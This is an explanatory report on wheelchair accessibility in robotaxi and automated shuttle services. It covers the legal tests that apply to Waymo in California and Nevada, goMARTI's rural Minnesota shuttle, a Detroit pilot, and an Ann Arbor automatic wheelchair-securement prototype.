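The vans do not provide equivalent response time, hours or capacity. Cutting the van fare to $7 would not change this, because the regulation requires equivalence on each point and a lower fare cannot make up for a slower response. Running the vans all night would fix the hours but not the wait or the unmet requests. The regulation does not define how large a difference is allowed, so it is unclear whether a seven-minute wait would count as equivalent to a six-minute one.

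Under the guidance, a company applies the test each time it is about to acquire a vehicle, looking at its existing service without the new vehicle. This company can buy another hundred ordinary cars whatever the result. If it buys a hundred new vans, they have to be accessible because the company failed the test. Once its existing service matches on all eight points, it may buy inaccessible vans too.

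### Is a van-shaped robotaxi a car or a van?

The difference arises because an exemption lets taxi firms buy "automobiles" that are not accessible. The test applies only when a firm buys another kind of new vehicle, including a van with fewer than eight seats.

This suits a company whose robotaxis are clearly cars, but Waymo's newer Ojai, made by the Chinese company Zeekr, is shaped more like a small van. The regulation defines many terms, including "bus" and "wheelchair", but not "automobile" or "van".

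Waymo could argue that the Ojai is an automobile because it works as a taxi and carries only a few people. The transportation department's guidance gives some support to that view, since its example of a vehicle outside the exemption is "a larger vehicle, like a van". A wheelchair user could reply that the Ojai's upright body makes it a van in the ordinary sense, and that having few seats does not settle the matter because the regulation explicitly covers small vans. They could also cite the guidance's statement that new technology and its benefits must be accessible to disabled people. That statement applies to every rule on buying vehicles, but it is general, and a court would probably hesitate to use it to override a specific exemption for automobiles.

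Under the second reading, Waymo would have to show before each purchase of new Ojais that its vans matched its robotaxis on waits, fares, hours and the other criteria, or else buy accessible vehicles. To show this, it would rely mainly on figures it does not publish.

Taxi firms have other duties that apply even if all their vehicles are cars. They may not refuse a passenger who can use an ordinary taxi, or make that passenger wait for a van with a lift. So a person who can move to a car seat, and whose wheelchair folds, is entitled to ride in the robotaxi. A taxi driver must also help to stow the wheelchair. The guidance bases this duty on taxi drivers' routine help with luggage, but a robotaxi has no driver to help any passenger with luggage. A passenger who can get into the seat but cannot lift the wheelchair into the trunk may be left at the curb. The regulation dates from 1991, when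 there was no reason to consider such a case.

Enforcement is weak. The transportation department wrote the rules but has no administrative power to enforce them against private companies, so it passes complaints to the Justice Department. Passengers can also sue. States can require more than federal law does, and both California and Nevada have rules specifically for robotaxis.

### What California's permit covers

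A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether and where the cars may drive on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

The California Public Utilities Commission requires a passenger safety plan for a service with no driver. According to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the plan must explain how passengers will identify the right car, get in and out safely and contact the company during the ride. It must also explain how the company will handle complaints and dangers such as a hostile person outside the car. These measures must be accessible to all passengers, including those with "limited mobility, vision impairments, or other disabilities".

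This requirement can help blind passengers, who need to find the right car to travel safely. But it concerns the safety of people who ride in the company's driverless vehicles and does not require any of those vehicles to be wheelchair-accessible, so a company can write a complete plan for a fleet that no power-wheelchair user can board.

The commission broadly aims to spread the benefits of automated vehicles to all communities, including disabled people. Heuser found in 2024 that it had declined to define "accessibility" and enforced no access requirements, such as a comparable service for wheelchair users. A working group on accessibility was no longer active. The state charges ride-hailing companies a small fee per trip to pay for wheelchair-accessible rides, but this program did not cover robotaxi companies.

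### The August 2026 approval

In January 2026, Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated safety plan so that it could carry passengers in more of Northern and Southern California and start using the Ojai there. The commission received 29 letters of support from business groups, cycling organisations, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and others. Three came from blindness organisations: the Foundation Fighting Blindness, the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, and the National Federation of the Blind of California.

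Both protests came from San Diego. The Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the city's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, feared that stalled robotaxis would block streets and tracks. It cited a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco and warned of disruption to paratransit as well as ordinary services. It also argued that robotaxis would harm the taxi trade and that local governments should have a say in whether they come. Its taxi advisory committee made a similar case about jobs and small businesses.

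Commission staff ruled both protests out of scope and approved the plan on August 14, 2026. They only had to check that the plan met existing requirements, and the commission's rules do not allow protests that reopen policies it has already settled. Road safety was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles, and local control belonged in the commission's broader rulemaking on automated vehicles.

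According to the staff's summary, neither protest complained that wheelchair users could not board. Such a complaint would probably have failed too. The commission accepts protests that a request is "discriminatory", but not if they would reargue an earlier order, and an earlier order had set the permit requirements without requiring an accessible vehicle.

### What disabled Californians have asked for

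In its March 2026 letter, *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego*, the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board asks the city to require Waymo to offer a full alternative, from the day it launches, for people who cannot use its standard vehicles. The board wants at least 10 percent of the fleet to be wheelchair-accessible and available around the clock, with waits comparable to everyone else's. It also wants help with boarding and securement, a dedicated telephone line for disability complaints, annual reports on those complaints, regular audits and some means of enforcement. The board worries that older people who are not used to smartphones could be stranded when something goes wrong.

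Making wheelchair vans 10 percent of the fleet would not necessarily produce equal waits. If free vehicles are scattered at random across a city, the typical distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. With a tenth as many free vans as free robotaxis, the nearest van would typically be about 3.2 times as far away as the nearest robotaxi. The gap would be smaller if the vans had fewer requests to serve and so were free more often, or if the company kept them near places where people often request them. Of the board's two demands, passengers would notice the one for equal waits, and a company might need well over or well under 10 percent to meet it.

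The letter went to the mayor, the city council and the transit system, none of which can impose these conditions. The commission had already refused to let cities veto robotaxi services, partly to avoid a patchwork of local rules. The letter is also dated three weeks after the deadline for protests against Waymo's request.

Disability organisations disagree about regulation. Heuser interviewed eight representatives of Californian and national organisations. Some trusted the companies to make their vehicles accessible without being required to, either because they had worked well with them or because they thought disabled customers would be profitable. Others, particularly those worried about safety, access and cost, wanted the state to set standards. Their priorities were wheelchair-accessible robotaxis, or an equivalent service, and a role for disabled people in designing, testing and regulating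 the vehicles.

Heuser's eight interviewees are too few to show how opinion divides among disabled Californians, and staff of advocacy groups may have closer contact with the companies than most passengers do. Still, the findings help explain why blind organisations might support a permit while wheelchair users object to the service. People who already benefit from the service have less need for a rule, and some of them have seen a company respond to their advice. The interviewees also said that if robotaxis draw passengers away from public transport, people in both groups who depend on buses and trains may suffer.

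### The open rulemaking

A wheelchair requirement would naturally belong in the commission's rulemaking R.25-08-013, to which its staff referred the San Diego protesters. The California Public Utilities Commission (2025) opened the rulemaking in August 2025 and listed topics that included partnerships with other carriers, privately owned automated cars, shared rides, airports and children traveling alone. It mentioned accessibility only as one of the perspectives it hoped to hear.

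A year later, the commission had still not reached a decision on wheelchair access. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated September 4, covers exemptions from older rules, the reinstatement of permits, changes to the areas and conditions in which the cars drive, airports, and reporting and safety procedures for purpose-built vehicles. Under the proposal, companies like Zoox would not need to seek exemptions for equipment that only a human driver needs. It leaves only one issue from this first stage undecided, the transport of unaccompanied minors. The commission could vote on the proposal as early as October 8, 2026. The rulemaking stays open whatever the result, so the commission could still take up access later.

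### Nevada's "if available"

Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* (2026), a robotaxi company must let passengers indicate that they need a wheelchair-accessible automated vehicle. If it cannot provide one, it must direct them to another accessible provider or means of transport, "if available". If there is none, the company would seem to comply by telling passengers so. Streetsblog reports a stronger requirement, that companies provide accessible vehicles on request, but the statute does not go that far.

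The same chapter forbids a company from charging people extra because of a physical disability. The ban covers only "transportation services", which the chapter defines as trips in a fully automated vehicle, so it does not appear to limit what a taxi firm charges a passenger referred by the robotaxi company.

Nevada already had the same wording for ride-hailing, as Public.Law's *NRS 706A.190* shows. But a robotaxi company chooses the vehicles in its fleet, while Uber does not usually own its drivers' cars and cannot easily have them rebuilt.

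### Kelsey Brickl's petition

On August 20, 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority voted unanimously to approve three robotaxi companies for Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) lists the limits for the first 12 months as 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari, a subsidiary of Uber.

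Six days later, Kelsey Brickl filed an emergency petition asking the authority to halt Waymo's launch. Brickl, a disability-rights advocate from New York who owns shares in Waymo's parent company, argued that Waymo had not arranged any alternative for passengers it could not carry. She petitioned against Waymo rather than Tesla partly because Tesla had said it was developing an accessible robotaxi.

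Brickl's wheelchair weighs 388 pounds and does not fold, and she cannot move to a car seat. When she tried to arrange a trip from the Las Vegas airport to a hotel on the Strip, Girnus reports, one company quoted $373 each way and hung up when she asked why it charged so much more than for an ordinary SUV. Another quoted $254 one way but only took wheelchairs weighing up to 300 pounds. Brickl and her husband changed hotels to buy a $1,000 arrival package that included transport, and the hotel had to find a vehicle.

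Waymo did not cause any of this, since it had not yet opened to the public in Las Vegas. Its approval did not let it serve the airport without separate permission from the county. Brickl argued that accessible transport in Las Vegas is already scarce and that a thousand robotaxis could take business from the companies that provide it. The decline of accessible taxis after Uber and Lyft arrived makes that fear reasonable, though it does not show whether the same thing would happen in Las Vegas, or how quickly.

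The authority did not address her argument about access. A spokesperson told Girnus that someone who is not a party to the case cannot challenge a decision within the agency and would have to go to court. Brickl replied that Nevada law allows people with a direct and substantial interest to intervene. Streetsblog adds that the law allows petitions for reversal within 15 days, a deadline Brickl had met. Both accounts of the law could be right if only parties may file these petitions, but then a passenger who learned of the case after the vote would be too late to become a party. Brickl said that, given her disabilities, she could not realistically bring an emergency lawsuit in Nevada.

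The authority said that a company must deal with the duty to direct passengers elsewhere before it receives its final permit, but did not explain what would satisfy that duty. Waymo promised to comply with the state's requirements and said it was looking at ways to go beyond them, but did not answer Girnus's questions about its plan. Brickl wanted to know which companies Waymo would send people to, and whether their vehicles could carry a wheelchair like hers.

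Waymo opened to the public in Las Vegas on September 14, 2026, despite the petition (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*). By October its help page listed the three taxi firms' telephone numbers, which partly answered Brickl's first question. It did not give the weight their vehicles could carry, their fares or their usual waits.

Sending passengers to these firms probably satisfies the wording of the state law, but it makes wheelchair users depend on taxi companies whose other customers Waymo is trying to win. If those companies shrink, Waymo's duty also shrinks because of the words "if available".

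Federal law might require more in Las Vegas, where, according to Herger, Waymo has its first fleet made up mainly of Ojais. If the Ojai is legally a van, a list of telephone numbers would have to meet the equivalent-service test. A passenger who has to phone three firms cannot book in the same way as one who taps a button, and the service would be even less equivalent if the taxis took longer or cost more. To pursue a claim, a wheelchair user would have to persuade the Justice Department to take up the case or go to court, as the Nevada regulator told Brickl to do.

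## A wheelchair-accessible self-driving shuttle in Grand Rapids, Minnesota

In Grand Rapids, a town of 11,280 people in northern Minnesota, power-wheelchair users can ride in the automated vehicles, whereas Waymo sends them to a separate van. The town's automated shuttle service, goMARTI, opened in October 2022 and gives free rides on request, with an operator in the driver's seat on every trip. The Minnesota Department of Transportation led the project, and its final report, MnDOT (2025), covers the 27-month first phase.

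Much of the push for the service came from Myrna Peterson, who co-founded a local accessibility group called Mobility Mania. She has used a wheelchair since a car accident nearly three decades ago, according to the Star Tribune's *Self-driving car project flourishes on Iron Range*. *Rural Minnesota transit system expands service with driverless vehicles* (Perkins, 2025) reports that she covers about 1,600 miles a year in it, in rain and snow, and quotes her as saying the service "literally gets me off the street". *The Grand Iron Range CAV Initiative* (Douma and Weiner, 2024), the University of Minnesota's evaluation, describes a rider who owned an accessible van but could not drive it. When nobody was free to take her, she made the whole trip in her wheelchair.

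### How the service worked

The first fleet consisted of five Toyota Sienna hybrid minivans with driving software from May Mobility, a Michigan company. Three had a rear ramp and room for one wheelchair user and two other passengers, so two wheelchair users could not ride together. The other two had no ramp and took up to five people. The planners had wanted electric vehicles but found none of that size that could take a ramp.

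Passengers booked by app or telephone and chose their pickup point and destination from about 70 stops across 17 square miles. The van drove directly between the two, though it sometimes picked up another passenger on the way.

During the first phase, the vans ran from 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. Tuesday to Friday and for part of each weekend day. The organizers chose these hours with Arrowhead Transit, the local bus operator, so that goMARTI would not take passengers from the bus, which circled the town from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. and reached each stop once an hour. Together the two services covered most of the day, but someone with a 10 a.m. clinic appointment still had to take the bus.

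### Who rode

The vans carried 18,698 passengers in 27 months, or 1.3 per service hour. That rate must count each van's hours separately, since the service carried around 160 passengers in about 50 hours each week, or roughly three an hour. Ridership doubled in the second full year, while the distance driven barely changed.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 5,685 | 11,566 |
| Miles driven | 101,847 | 102,046 |
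| Average wait | 9.95 minutes | 9.03 minutes |
| Shared rides | 5% | 8% |
| Automated share of driving, lowest and highest month | 30.5% and 89% | 87.4% and 92.6% |
| Days with manual driving only | 24 | 7 |
| Days closed | 3 | 5 |

MnDOT reports that 891 different people booked and completed a ride, and that 57 percent rode weekly and 16 percent daily. These percentages cannot apply to all 891. The vans carried about 220 passengers a week in 2024, but 57 percent of 891 people riding weekly would have made more than 500 trips a week. The percentages may describe only those who were riding regularly at the time.

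The report gives no total for wheelchair trips, although the project's dashboard kept separate figures for the accessible vans. The only public count is in the University of Minnesota's *The goMARTI Self-Driving Shuttle Pilot Program*, a summary for policymakers. By the end of May 2024, the service had given more than 750 "wheelchair-accessible rides" and carried more than 10,000 riders. That is about nine wheelchair-accessible rides a week, or roughly 7 percent of the total. Wheelchair users make up a little over 1 percent of Americans, so they seem to have used goMARTI far more than would be expected from their share of the population.

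How many people this helped is less clear, because a few regulars could account for most of the 750 rides. Douma and Weiner note that the two founders of Mobility Mania, one of them a wheelchair user, were among the most frequent riders.

The published figures also do not show whether wheelchair users waited longer than other passengers. Only three of the five vans could carry wheelchair users, and passengers who could walk might already be using those three. By the square-root rule applied earlier to San Diego's proposed fleet, the nearest accessible van would typically have been about 1.3 times as far away as the nearest van of any kind. That gap is much smaller than it would be in a fleet with one accessible vehicle in ten, but the rule is only a rough guide for a fleet of five vans.

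### Moving the stops

The team first placed stops near clusters of businesses and named them after street intersections to try to be impartial. But residents find their way by landmarks, so the team renamed the stops after the nearest shop or building. A more serious problem was that many older and disabled people couldn't walk a block to reach a stop. A stop that looks close on a map may have a ditch or a strip of grass between it and the door.

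In May 2023 goMARTI added a stop at the door of the Essentia Health clinic. In September it began stopping at the doors of four senior living facilities, a Target and a grocery store. These changes made the service more like paratransit, but riders did not have to book a day ahead. Douma and Weiner had held focus groups at two of the senior facilities, and door stops were among the improvements that participants wanted.

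MnDOT reports that passengers used the Target stop much more after the move. Stops at the door cannot explain all of the growth in ridership, because ridership rose 52 percent between the second and third quarters of 2023, and most of the third quarter had passed before the September changes.

Snow was another obstacle because plows push it into the strip between the sidewalk and the road, leaving a snowbank between the passenger and the van. A rear ramp also needs clear, level ground behind the van. After inspecting the stops during the first winter, the team moved eight of them, many by only 10 to 20 feet, so that the doors and ramps lined up with ground that crews kept clear. The fix is inexpensive, but somebody has to check the stops again after each heavy snowfall.

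The best stops for passengers are sometimes difficult for the software. Clinics and senior housing often have covered driveways or busy parking lots, where cars and pedestrians move unpredictably and an automated van has to drive slowly. Operators drove through some of these places manually until May Mobility had enough data to automate the driving there. If a company judged itself only by its automated miles, it would have had a reason to keep the stops on the street.

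Minnesota's winter cold may deter people from waiting at even a well-placed stop. Some focus-group members had never tried the service because they feared standing in the cold if the van came late. MnDOT wanted covered, accessible shelters at every stop, but the budget was too small.

### Booking by telephone

Passengers without a smartphone could call First Call for Help, a local call center staffed around the clock. In two years it answered 3,306 calls about goMARTI, which led to 1,524 completed rides, about 14 percent of the total. The project team was prepared to scale back the call center if people moved to the app, but the share of rides booked by phone held at around 15 percent after the first six months, even as ridership grew.

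The call center's staff knew the town, which helped when a caller described a destination by what stood next to it. They also helped people install the app and asked callers for feedback, because callers did not receive the app's rating requests. Wheelchair users in Grand Rapids could book by phone or through the app, like any other passenger, while those in Las Vegas have to phone because Waymo's app offers them no vehicle.

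Phone calls don't suit everyone, either. One rider with a traumatic brain injury told the project that taking the bus had meant long calls and unpredictable arrival times, so they had given up therapy and medical appointments. With goMARTI, they had been to six appointments.

### How much the vans drove themselves

The software did 30.5 percent of the driving in January 2023 and 89 percent by November, and its share stayed near 90 percent throughout 2024. Some of the increase came from better software, which could steer around snowbanks and parked cars and braked less often for falling snow.

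Other changes also helped. The team lowered the vans' speeds on side roads in winter and favored the main roads, which the city plows first. It also trained operators not to take over unnecessarily. January 2024 had nine days of snow, compared with 15 the year before. The rise from 30 to 90 percent therefore reflects changes in operations and weather as well as the software.

Automating 90 percent of the driving is also very different from completing 90 percent of trips without a driver. When Douma and Weiner did their research, operators still made unprotected left turns and drove through roundabouts manually. A trip with one such turn may be almost entirely automated but still need a person on board.

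Below 0°F the vans' lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, stopped working, so the operators drove by hand. At −22°F the cameras also failed and the service closed, but this happened only a few times. Operators also drove by hand from May 24 to June 9, 2023, because of a technical fault. A van with no steering wheel or pedals would have left its passengers without a ride on all of these days, and in very cold weather they would have had the fewest other ways to travel.

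The safety record was good. MnDOT lists two minor collisions in about 225,000 miles. A scooter rider ran into the back of one van, and another vehicle hit a van from behind at a railroad crossing. Neither collision caused injuries, and the project concluded that automation was not at fault. Because operators were ready to take over at any moment, the record reflects the performance of both the software and the operators.

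### What the operators did

Operators lowered the ramp, helped each wheelchair user aboard and fastened the straps. Their training covered both manual and electric wheelchairs, which differ a lot in size and weight. Peterson let them practice loading and unloading her, and lent the team her spare electric wheelchair.

MnDOT states that no automated vehicle could load and secure a wheelchair without a person's help, and calls automatic loading and securement essential for an accessible service with no operator. Engineers in Ann Arbor, Michigan, have built a prototype for automatic securement. Until something like it is ready for daily use, goMARTI could not carry wheelchair users without an operator, even if the software could handle every road in town. State law also requires a licensed driver.

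The operators also helped riders in other ways, from explaining the app to assisting them between the door and the van. In KAXE's *GoMARTI party celebrates launch of expanded rural autonomous transit* (2025), Peterson said that riding was "a social event for me as well". Several of the blind robotaxi passengers quoted earlier liked having no driver because they did not want to socialize. In a town this size, an operator can more easily get to know the regulars and learn which of them want to talk.

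The first phase provided much less information about other disabilities. MnDOT says the second phase could explore the needs of people with sight, hearing, intellectual or developmental disabilities.

### Did automation make the difference?

Almost 99 percent of goMARTI's app ratings were four or five stars, and 98 percent of survey respondents would recommend the service. But the app received only 2,011 ratings for 13,418 completed rides, and a satisfied regular passenger could leave one after every trip. The survey also probably missed people who could never reach a stop, because respondents volunteered after taking a free ride.

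The project reports that riders felt 39 percent more comfortable after a trip than people did beforehand. It compares 451 surveys from before riding with 472 from afterward, so the two groups cannot have been identical. People too nervous to ride would have appeared only in the first group.

Douma and Weiner draw on 105 post-ride surveys and 17 interviews, mostly with people from organizations that ran, funded or supported the project. Their focus groups are more informative because they included people who had not ridden the shuttle. Staff at the local college, for example, thought some students would avoid a free service because of the stigma of not owning a car.

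The free fare makes the ridership hard to interpret. About 18 percent of the town's residents live in poverty, and some trips would surely not have happened at the price of a taxi. But the free fare is also a large part of what makes the service accessible to disabled people on low incomes, so it would be odd to treat it only as a distortion of the ridership figures.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody compared goMARTI with an ordinary van service. A service with the same five minivans, operators, stops, app, call center and free fare, but without the driving software, would have given passengers the same ramp and straps and probably a similar wait. The days of manual driving in 2023 allowed a rough comparison, but MnDOT does not report whether ridership or ratings differed on those days. It does conclude that the "most successful and impactful part" of the project was on-demand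 transit, rather than the automated driving it had set out to test.

Automation may have mattered most as a way to raise money, because a town could not have made the same case for funding five ordinary vans. The state paid its share through a program for automated vehicles, and the second phase depends on a $9.3 million federal grant for advanced transport technology.

The money might also have done more good elsewhere. People whom Douma and Weiner consulted suggested more support for Rural Rides, which compensates volunteers for driving others in their own cars, and recalled a former voucher scheme that made taxis cheaper for people on low incomes. Both could help someone who can sit in a car seat, but they would do little for a power-wheelchair user unless the volunteer or the taxi firm had a vehicle with a ramp.

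### The second phase

The expanded service began in September 2025, and its funding keeps rides free through 2028. It added the nearby communities of Cohasset, Deer River and Ball Club, including stops on the Leech Lake Band of Ojibwe's reservation, and now has more than 150 stops. The vans run from 10 a.m. to 9 p.m. Monday to Saturday, with shorter hours on Sunday. An operator told KAXE that the morning hours were particularly popular. Those hours overlap with the bus's schedule from when goMARTI began, an overlap the organizers had originally tried to avoid.

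Three more vehicles, none of them automated, joined the fleet, according to KAXE's *Grand Rapids autonomous transit expanding to nearby cities, tribal stops* (2025). That article describes one as fully electric and the other two as hybrids with wheelchair access, while the station's October report describes all three as accessible electric vans. Adding non-automated vans makes sense if passengers mainly value being able to request a ride.

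By October 2025 the service had given 35,000 rides. If that total counts rides the way the first phase counted passengers, monthly use had risen from about 960 in 2024 to more than 1,600. The automated vans drove themselves about 90 percent of the time, the same as a year earlier. In August 2025 KAXE reported that waits averaged seven to 11 minutes, with some fluctuation, and that there was some confusion about where the stops were. The service area grew soon afterward, and the longer distances may have lengthened the waits.

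In February, KAXE's *Public transit trip planning app expands to Greater Minnesota* (2026) reported that a state agency would pay to add goMARTI that spring to an app that covers many rural transit services. *GoMARTI*, the shuttle's entry in the state service directory Help Me Connect, still lists free rides, wheelchair access and an operator on board at all times. Ridership figures for 2026 and a count of wheelchair trips do not appear to be public.

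The organizers also have to find a way to pay for the service after 2028. MnDOT warns that ending a project that people rely on, without a plan or a clear explanation, can damage a community's trust. Disabled riders would have the most to lose, since many cannot go back to driving.

### An earlier shuttle in Detroit

*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot of an automated shuttle for older and disabled people in a big city, Detroit. The service linked two residential communities with a medical center for 13 weeks early in the COVID-19 pandemic and carried about 1,500 passengers. The shuttle had 11 seats, but pandemic rules limited it to one passenger and an operator. It followed a fixed route at no more than 11 miles per hour, and only in dry weather.

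The manufacturer refused to release its operating data, so the researchers relied on what the operators saw, which shows what can go wrong but not how often. The worst problem was sudden braking, which often happened when the shuttle lost its positioning signal. One passenger was standing and holding a support ring when an emergency stop threw them off balance, causing minor injuries. Another time, the shuttle swerved by nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the operator from the seat.

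A hard stop can make a passenger with poor balance fall. The goMARTI vans reduced this risk because everyone rode seated, as in an ordinary minivan.

The shuttle in Detroit had trouble with situations that a person would have handled easily. In cold weather, its sensors registered steam from manholes as a solid object, so the shuttle sometimes braked and accelerated repeatedly until the operator took control. It could not drive around a parked car or a work zone, so it waited until the obstacle was gone. At intersections, the operator had to decide when it was safe to go. Douma and Weiner report that a low-speed shuttle in Rochester, Minnesota, had similar trouble because its sensors mistook rain and leaves for obstacles.

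Boarding was also difficult at some stops because the ramp, which was long to keep its slope gentle, had no room to lower. Hooks held wheelchairs firmly during the ride, but passengers struggled to fasten them on their own, especially the hooks behind the chair. Some passengers were surprised that an automated shuttle had an operator on board, but Zhong and colleagues report that the operator was essential for older and disabled passengers.

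The technology has improved since then, and May Mobility's vans could already steer around parked cars. The ramp problem is more lasting because it comes from the ramp's length and the space at the curb.

### What would work in a larger city

Telephone booking and stops at clinic doors would be at least as useful in a large city, where more people live without cars, but the stops would be harder to arrange. Grand Rapids had few existing stops to work around, its city engineer reviewed each location, and many destinations had their own parking lots. On a crowded street, a van has to find room for its rear ramp among buses, delivery vehicles and parked cars. Even in Grand Rapids, other vehicles often waited in the spaces the shuttle needed.

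The short waits would be even harder to reproduce. Grand Rapids had one van for every 2,256 residents. At that ratio, a city of a million people would need more than 440 vans, each with an operator. A dense city could manage with fewer if trips were shorter and more passengers shared them, but sharing adds detours. Each of goMARTI's accessible vans also holds only one wheelchair.

Even in Jacksonville, Florida, which has about a million residents, the automated shuttle service is small. It carried just over 15,200 passengers in its first year, according to Metro Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026). That is only about a third more than goMARTI carried in 2024, although the Jacksonville shuttle was new and serves a small part of the city.

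Keeping a person on board in large cities is partly a political choice. In September 2026 the Minneapolis City Council was considering requiring paid, licensed drivers to monitor automated vehicles, including Waymo's, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026). Such a rule would help wheelchair users only if the drivers rode in the vehicles and were trained to secure wheelchairs, and if the vehicles had ramps.

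## Securing a wheelchair without an attendant: the Ann Arbor prototype

On goMARTI's vans, an operator has to fasten every wheelchair to the floor by hand. Engineers at the University of Michigan and May Mobility, which supplies goMARTI's driving software, have built a system that wheelchair users can work themselves with a few buttons. All 12 people who tried it docked their wheelchairs, but the automatic seat belt fitted only about half of them properly.

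### Why a wheelchair cannot simply be parked

When a van brakes, an unsecured wheelchair can keep moving forward because, unlike the van's seats, it isn't bolted to the floor. An article in the trade magazine Mobility Management puts the deceleration in a hard stop at 0.75 g, or three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity. The writer knows of no power wheelchair or scooter whose brakes can repeatedly hold against that.

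A crash is far more violent. The University of Michigan's transportation research institute (UMTRI, 2024) tests securement devices in a simulated 30 mph frontal crash with a deceleration of 20 g. At a constant 20 g, a vehicle would stop from 30 mph in 0.07 seconds, over about 18 inches.

The force needed to hold a wheelchair is its mass times the deceleration, so in pounds it is the chair's weight times the number of g. For a 388-pound power wheelchair like Kelsey Brickl's, the figures are:

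- hard braking at 0.75 g: 388 × 0.75 = 291 pounds;
- a crash at 20 g: 388 × 20 = 7,760 pounds, or about 34,500 newtons.

The standard test uses a substitute wheelchair that weighs 187 pounds, so holding it at 20 g takes 3,740 pounds of force. A device can therefore pass without holding a chair as heavy as Brickl's.

A wheelchair passenger needs a belt as well as a secured chair. Without the belt, a crash throws them out of the chair, and if the chair is loose, it hits them from behind. UMTRI's *Evaluation of Wheelchair Tiedown Loads* analyses about 1,500 crash tests, in which the load on the securement rose with the combined weight of chair and dummy and also depended on whether the belt was attached to the chair or the vehicle. If the belt is attached only to the chair, the securement has to hold both chair and passenger. A 170-pound passenger would add 3,400 pounds at 20 g, for a total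 of 11,160 pounds.

In practice, problems with the belt are more common than problems with the securement. *Development of an Automated Wheelchair Tiedown Restraint System* (Klinich, Manary and colleagues, 2022) describes an investigation of 69 incidents, mostly frontal crashes, involving 74 people in wheelchairs. Of these, 81 percent were using their securement properly, and it failed in only one case, but only 29 percent were wearing a lap and shoulder belt properly. About 62 percent had serious injuries, and ten cases were fatal. Investigators may have chosen the more serious incidents, so wheelchair users in general probably face a lower risk.

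### The devices already in use

The most common way to secure a wheelchair is with four straps. A helper anchors them to strong points on the vehicle floor, hooks them to the wheelchair's frame and tightens them. The straps fit a wide range of wheelchairs and work well in crashes, but few wheelchair users can attach them alone. The helper usually has to guide the seat belt around the armrests as well.

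People who drive from their wheelchairs often use a docking station instead. A bolt under the chair locks into a device on the floor without anyone else's help. But the bolt hangs low enough to catch on door thresholds, and a soft tire or a heavy bag can misalign it. In one study, half the users needed more than one attempt to dock. Each station also suits one wheelchair in one vehicle, so the method does not work for a shared fleet.

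Some city buses have rear-facing compartments, where the passenger backs the wheelchair against a barrier so that braking presses the chair into it. The passenger needs no straps or belt. Klinich and colleagues describe a trial in which 20 people rode a bus for 15 minutes with each of three systems. They rated the rear-facing compartment and an automatic docking station as faster and easier than straps. Fourteen preferred the docking station, and many disliked riding backwards or being unable to see the stops.

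Rear-facing compartments are acceptable on large buses because a heavy vehicle changes speed less in a collision. If a two-ton car travelling at 30 mph hit a stationary vehicle and the two moved off together, a 15-ton bus would gain about 3.5 mph, while a 2.5-ton minivan would gain about 13 mph. Federal guidelines reflect this difference. On vehicles of 30,000 pounds or more, securement has to withstand only 2,000 pounds of forward force per wheelchair, according to Corada's *T603.3 Design Load* (2016). That would hold Brickl's chair at about 5 g.

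Facing backwards in a wheelchair is dangerous in a small vehicle. Miriam Manary, one of the Ann Arbor engineers, explains in School Transportation News' *Breaking Down Wheelchair Crash Testing at TSD Conference* that rear-facing wheelchairs consistently fail crash tests because they are not built to take the load in that direction. In early tests, seatbacks collapsed and the dummies' heads hit the inside of the vehicle. The risk remains in an automated vehicle, however carefully it drives, because another driver can hit it at high speed.

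Klinich and colleagues compare these devices with the one they set out to build:

| Device | Can passengers use it alone? | Suitable for crashes in a small vehicle? | Which wheelchairs fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four straps and a seat belt | No | Yes | Most |
| Bolt docking and a seat belt | Yes | Yes | One chair matched to one vehicle |
| Rear-facing compartment | Yes | No | Most |
| Universal docking and an automatic belt | Yes | Yes | Any with the standard attachment |

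### How the prototype works

The team first built its system into two minivan mock-ups in a laboratory, with money from the federal road safety agency. The U.S. Department of Transportation then ran the Inclusive Design Challenge, which offered $5 million in prizes for designs to help disabled people use automated vehicles. According to May Mobility (2021), the Ann Arbor team was one of ten semifinalists and received $300,000. The company planned to use the devices in its public shuttles.

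For the competition, the team fitted the system to a Ford Transit van converted to electric power. A person drove it, but it had batteries under the floor and limited cabin space, like the automated shuttles May Mobility was developing. *Independent Safety for Wheelchair Users in Automated Vehicles* (Klinich, Orton and colleagues, 2022) describes each step of a trip.

The passenger boards by a lift at the side door. The team chose side entry because wheelchair users had told researchers that they preferred boarding from the sidewalk to going into the street behind a vehicle. Several volunteers would have preferred a ramp to the lift. The passenger controls that Klinich and colleagues describe are for docking and the belt, not the lift, so passengers in a driverless version would also need a way to operate it.

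Once inside, the passenger turns and backs into a space in roughly the third row, beside the window, where the side air bag can protect them. Yellow tape marks the edges and center of the space. Paratransit drivers who tried the van, including some from Arrowhead Transit, the bus operator in Grand Rapids, suggested better markings. Two screens on the backs of the front seats show views from overhead cameras, so passengers can see behind them without twisting.

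The wheelchair then locks to the vehicle by two upright tubes low on its back. Their size and position follow the Universal Docking Interface Geometry, a published set of measurements similar in purpose to the trailer hitch standard, which lets any truck pull any trailer. Each tube must be 22 mm thick and 75 mm long. The tubes must be 222 to 333 mm apart, with their lower ends 203 mm above the floor. Because they are behind the chair, they do not catch on the ground as a bolt underneath can.

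When the passenger presses a button, two hooks in the vehicle move outward until they catch the tubes. Each hook has its own motor, so the chair does not have to be exactly in the middle. Lights above the hooks go out when both have caught. The team made the buttons large enough to press with a fist, because two people in the laboratory trial could not work the original controls with their fingers.

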